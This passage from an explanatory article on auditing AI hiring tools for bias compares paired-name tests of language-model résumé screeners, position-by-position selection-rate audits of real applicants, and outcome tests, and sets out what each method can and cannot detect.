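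The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among human employers. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no clear gap.

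Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the later models also favored women, by up to 5.8 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points.

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first went too far and then improved. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, and they offer a similar explanation. Neither team could observe the training, so these explanations are guesses.

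The evidence for a trend over time is also weak. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Two of Meta's models, released four months apart in 2024, had gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points, which differ by more than the gaps for OpenAI's 2024 and 2026 models. The results do establish that the gap depends on the model, so an employer cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to another. The wording of the instructions may also affect the gap, but Gao and colleagues used the same prompt throughout.

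Gaebler's team first compared the models' selection rates for different groups, but the results were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*. Comparing pairs of candidates with the same qualifications is more precise because random differences between applicants don't affect the results.

### When the average gap is close to zero

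A model can score men and women equally on average and still treat them differently in most jobs. In *Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random, and models then scored the résumés. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

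In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, notes that the gap in scores was only about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Telling the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while telling them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

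The study also tested résumé writing, a stage that ordinary paired tests leave out. The models wrote different résumés for men and women. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, so hiding names may not hide gender from a screener. If a model describes a woman's experience less impressively than an equally qualified man's, the two will no longer look equally qualified, and even a screener that treats equal résumés equally will carry that difference into its decisions.

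*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) switched the name and gender on more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs and also found gaps that varied by occupation. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern among human employers. Some companies favored men and others favored women, although there was no average gap between men and women.

### One hiring vendor's real applicants

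Invented applications show how a screener responds to a signal, but not what happens to real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, the company whose rejections tended to fall on the same people. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of at least 50 people already in the job and either recommended the applicant or did not.

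Together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately and counted adverse impact wherever a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions attracted many applicants. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and Asian applicants sent 14.74%.

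An invented example with two jobs shows how pooling hides such gaps:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.83 |

Pooling data from two jobs can hide unequal treatment in one if equal treatment in the other raises the average enough to pass an audit. At Berkeley, pooling had the opposite effect and made admissions look biased against women when most individual departments were not. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately. They note that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let a vendor merge the data from all its clients.

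Checking hundreds of positions one by one will turn up some large gaps by chance. Before the researchers corrected for this, 17.6% of positions seemed to have adverse impact against Black applicants. But only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so many positions had too little data to check, and the researchers expect their totals are too low.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers describe the pattern as "real discrimination happening job by job". Selection rates can't support that description if "discrimination" means treating equally qualified people differently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Adverse impact can be enough to start a legal investigation, but it doesn't determine the findings.

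Careful selection and random selection can produce the same selection rates. If the selector picked the 200 people from group B at random instead of by the common threshold, the ratio of selection rates would stay at 0.40, but a group B candidate who scores 0.9 would have only a one in five chance of a place.

A paired test would not have found the gaps at pymetrics either. The models scored applicants on how they played the games, so changing an applicant's name would not have changed the score. If the games measured what the jobs required, the gaps may reflect real differences between the applicants. Otherwise, the models rejected good candidates from some groups more often than from others. To find out, someone would have to track how applicants performed in the job.

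### Do the people selected from one group do better?

The outcome test, which goes back to Gary Becker, uses data on how well the people hired perform. If an employer demands more from one group than from another, the people it hires from that group should do better on average. An auditor therefore compares precision, the share of selected candidates who turn out to be qualified, across groups. The auditor doesn't need to know what the employer knew about each candidate or have outcomes for the people it rejected.

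The test works in some cases and fails in others, as the applicant pool shows:

| How the selector chooses | Precision: A | Precision: B | What the outcome test suggests | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold, 700 places | 90% | 90% | Same standard | Same standard |
| Equal opportunity, 700 places | 90% | 78% | Lower standard for B | Lower standard for B |
| Common threshold, 1,300 places | 75% | 66% | Lower standard for B | Same standard |
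| Everyone in A who scores 0.5 or more; in B, everyone at 0.9 and 120 of the 300 at 0.5 | 75% | 75% | Same standard | Higher standard for B |

With 1,300 places, the selector accepts everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Group A has higher precision only because more of its members score 0.9. This is infra-marginality again, since precision is an average over everyone selected, including people far above the standard. In the last row, the same effect hides unequal treatment. The two groups have equal precision, even though a candidate who scores 0.5 is certain of a place in group A and has a 40% chance in group B.

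An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing only the people who barely got in. With 1,300 places, those people have a score of 0.5 in both groups, and half of them succeed in each. If the auditor cannot see the scores, comparing strict and lenient decision makers may help, as economists have done with judges who set bail. Suppose an employer assigns applicants to recruiters at random. Out of 100 applicants from one group, a strict recruiter hires 50, of whom 45 succeed, and a lenient one hires 60, of whom 50 succeed. The lenient recruiter's ten extra hires produced five extra successes, so about half of the people near that recruiter's standard succeed. The auditor can repeat the calculation for the other group. This works only if the lenient recruiter would also have hired everyone the strict one did, and it takes a lot of data.

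Biased records make the outcome test unreliable, however carefully the auditor chooses whom to compare. If a manager wrongly records some of group B's good workers as failures, the group's precision will look too low, and the employer will seem to have favored group B even though the manager underrates it.

### An employer can pass one test and fail another

Anna and Ben both scored 110, but Ben's group has a lower average. Suppose the group averages reflect real differences in ability. An employer estimates ability with Kelley's formula and hires anyone whose estimate is above 107. It would hire Anna and reject Ben, so it would fail a paired test. But it would pass an outcome test that compares only hires who barely cleared the cutoff, because their expected ability is 107 in both groups.

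Another employer ignores groups and hires everyone who scores above 110, so it would pass the paired test. Candidates who score just above 110 have an expected ability of about 108 in Anna's group and 106 in Ben's, so the employer would appear to favor Ben's group under the outcome test.

Both results are valid, because the tests define "equally qualified" differently. In the paired test it means having the same record, and in the outcome test it means having the same expected performance. An auditor has to choose between these meanings before choosing a test. American employment law largely favors the paired test, because it doesn't let an employer rate Ben lower based on group averages.

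To check equal opportunity itself, an auditor must compare true positive rates between groups, which requires knowing how many rejected candidates would have succeeded. A selector could estimate this by accepting a random sample of the people it would normally reject, but few would be willing to do that.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Different responses to the same record | Bad criteria applied to everyone; bias at later stages or at other levels of qualification | Many invented applications and the responses to them |
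| Selection rates, position by position | Practices that reject one group more often | Whether the rejected people were as qualified as those selected | Each applicant's group, position and result |
| Outcome test, everyone selected | Large differences in the standard for each group | Unequal standards that differences in the groups' scores hide; it can also raise false alarms | Outcomes for the people selected |
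| Outcome test, people who barely got in | Different standards for people near the cutoff | Coarse scores; bias in the recorded outcomes | Outcomes, plus scores or randomly assigned decision makers |
| True positive rates | Unequal chances for people who would succeed | Why the chances differ, and whether people with equal scores got equal decisions | Outcomes for the selected and for a random sample of the rejected |
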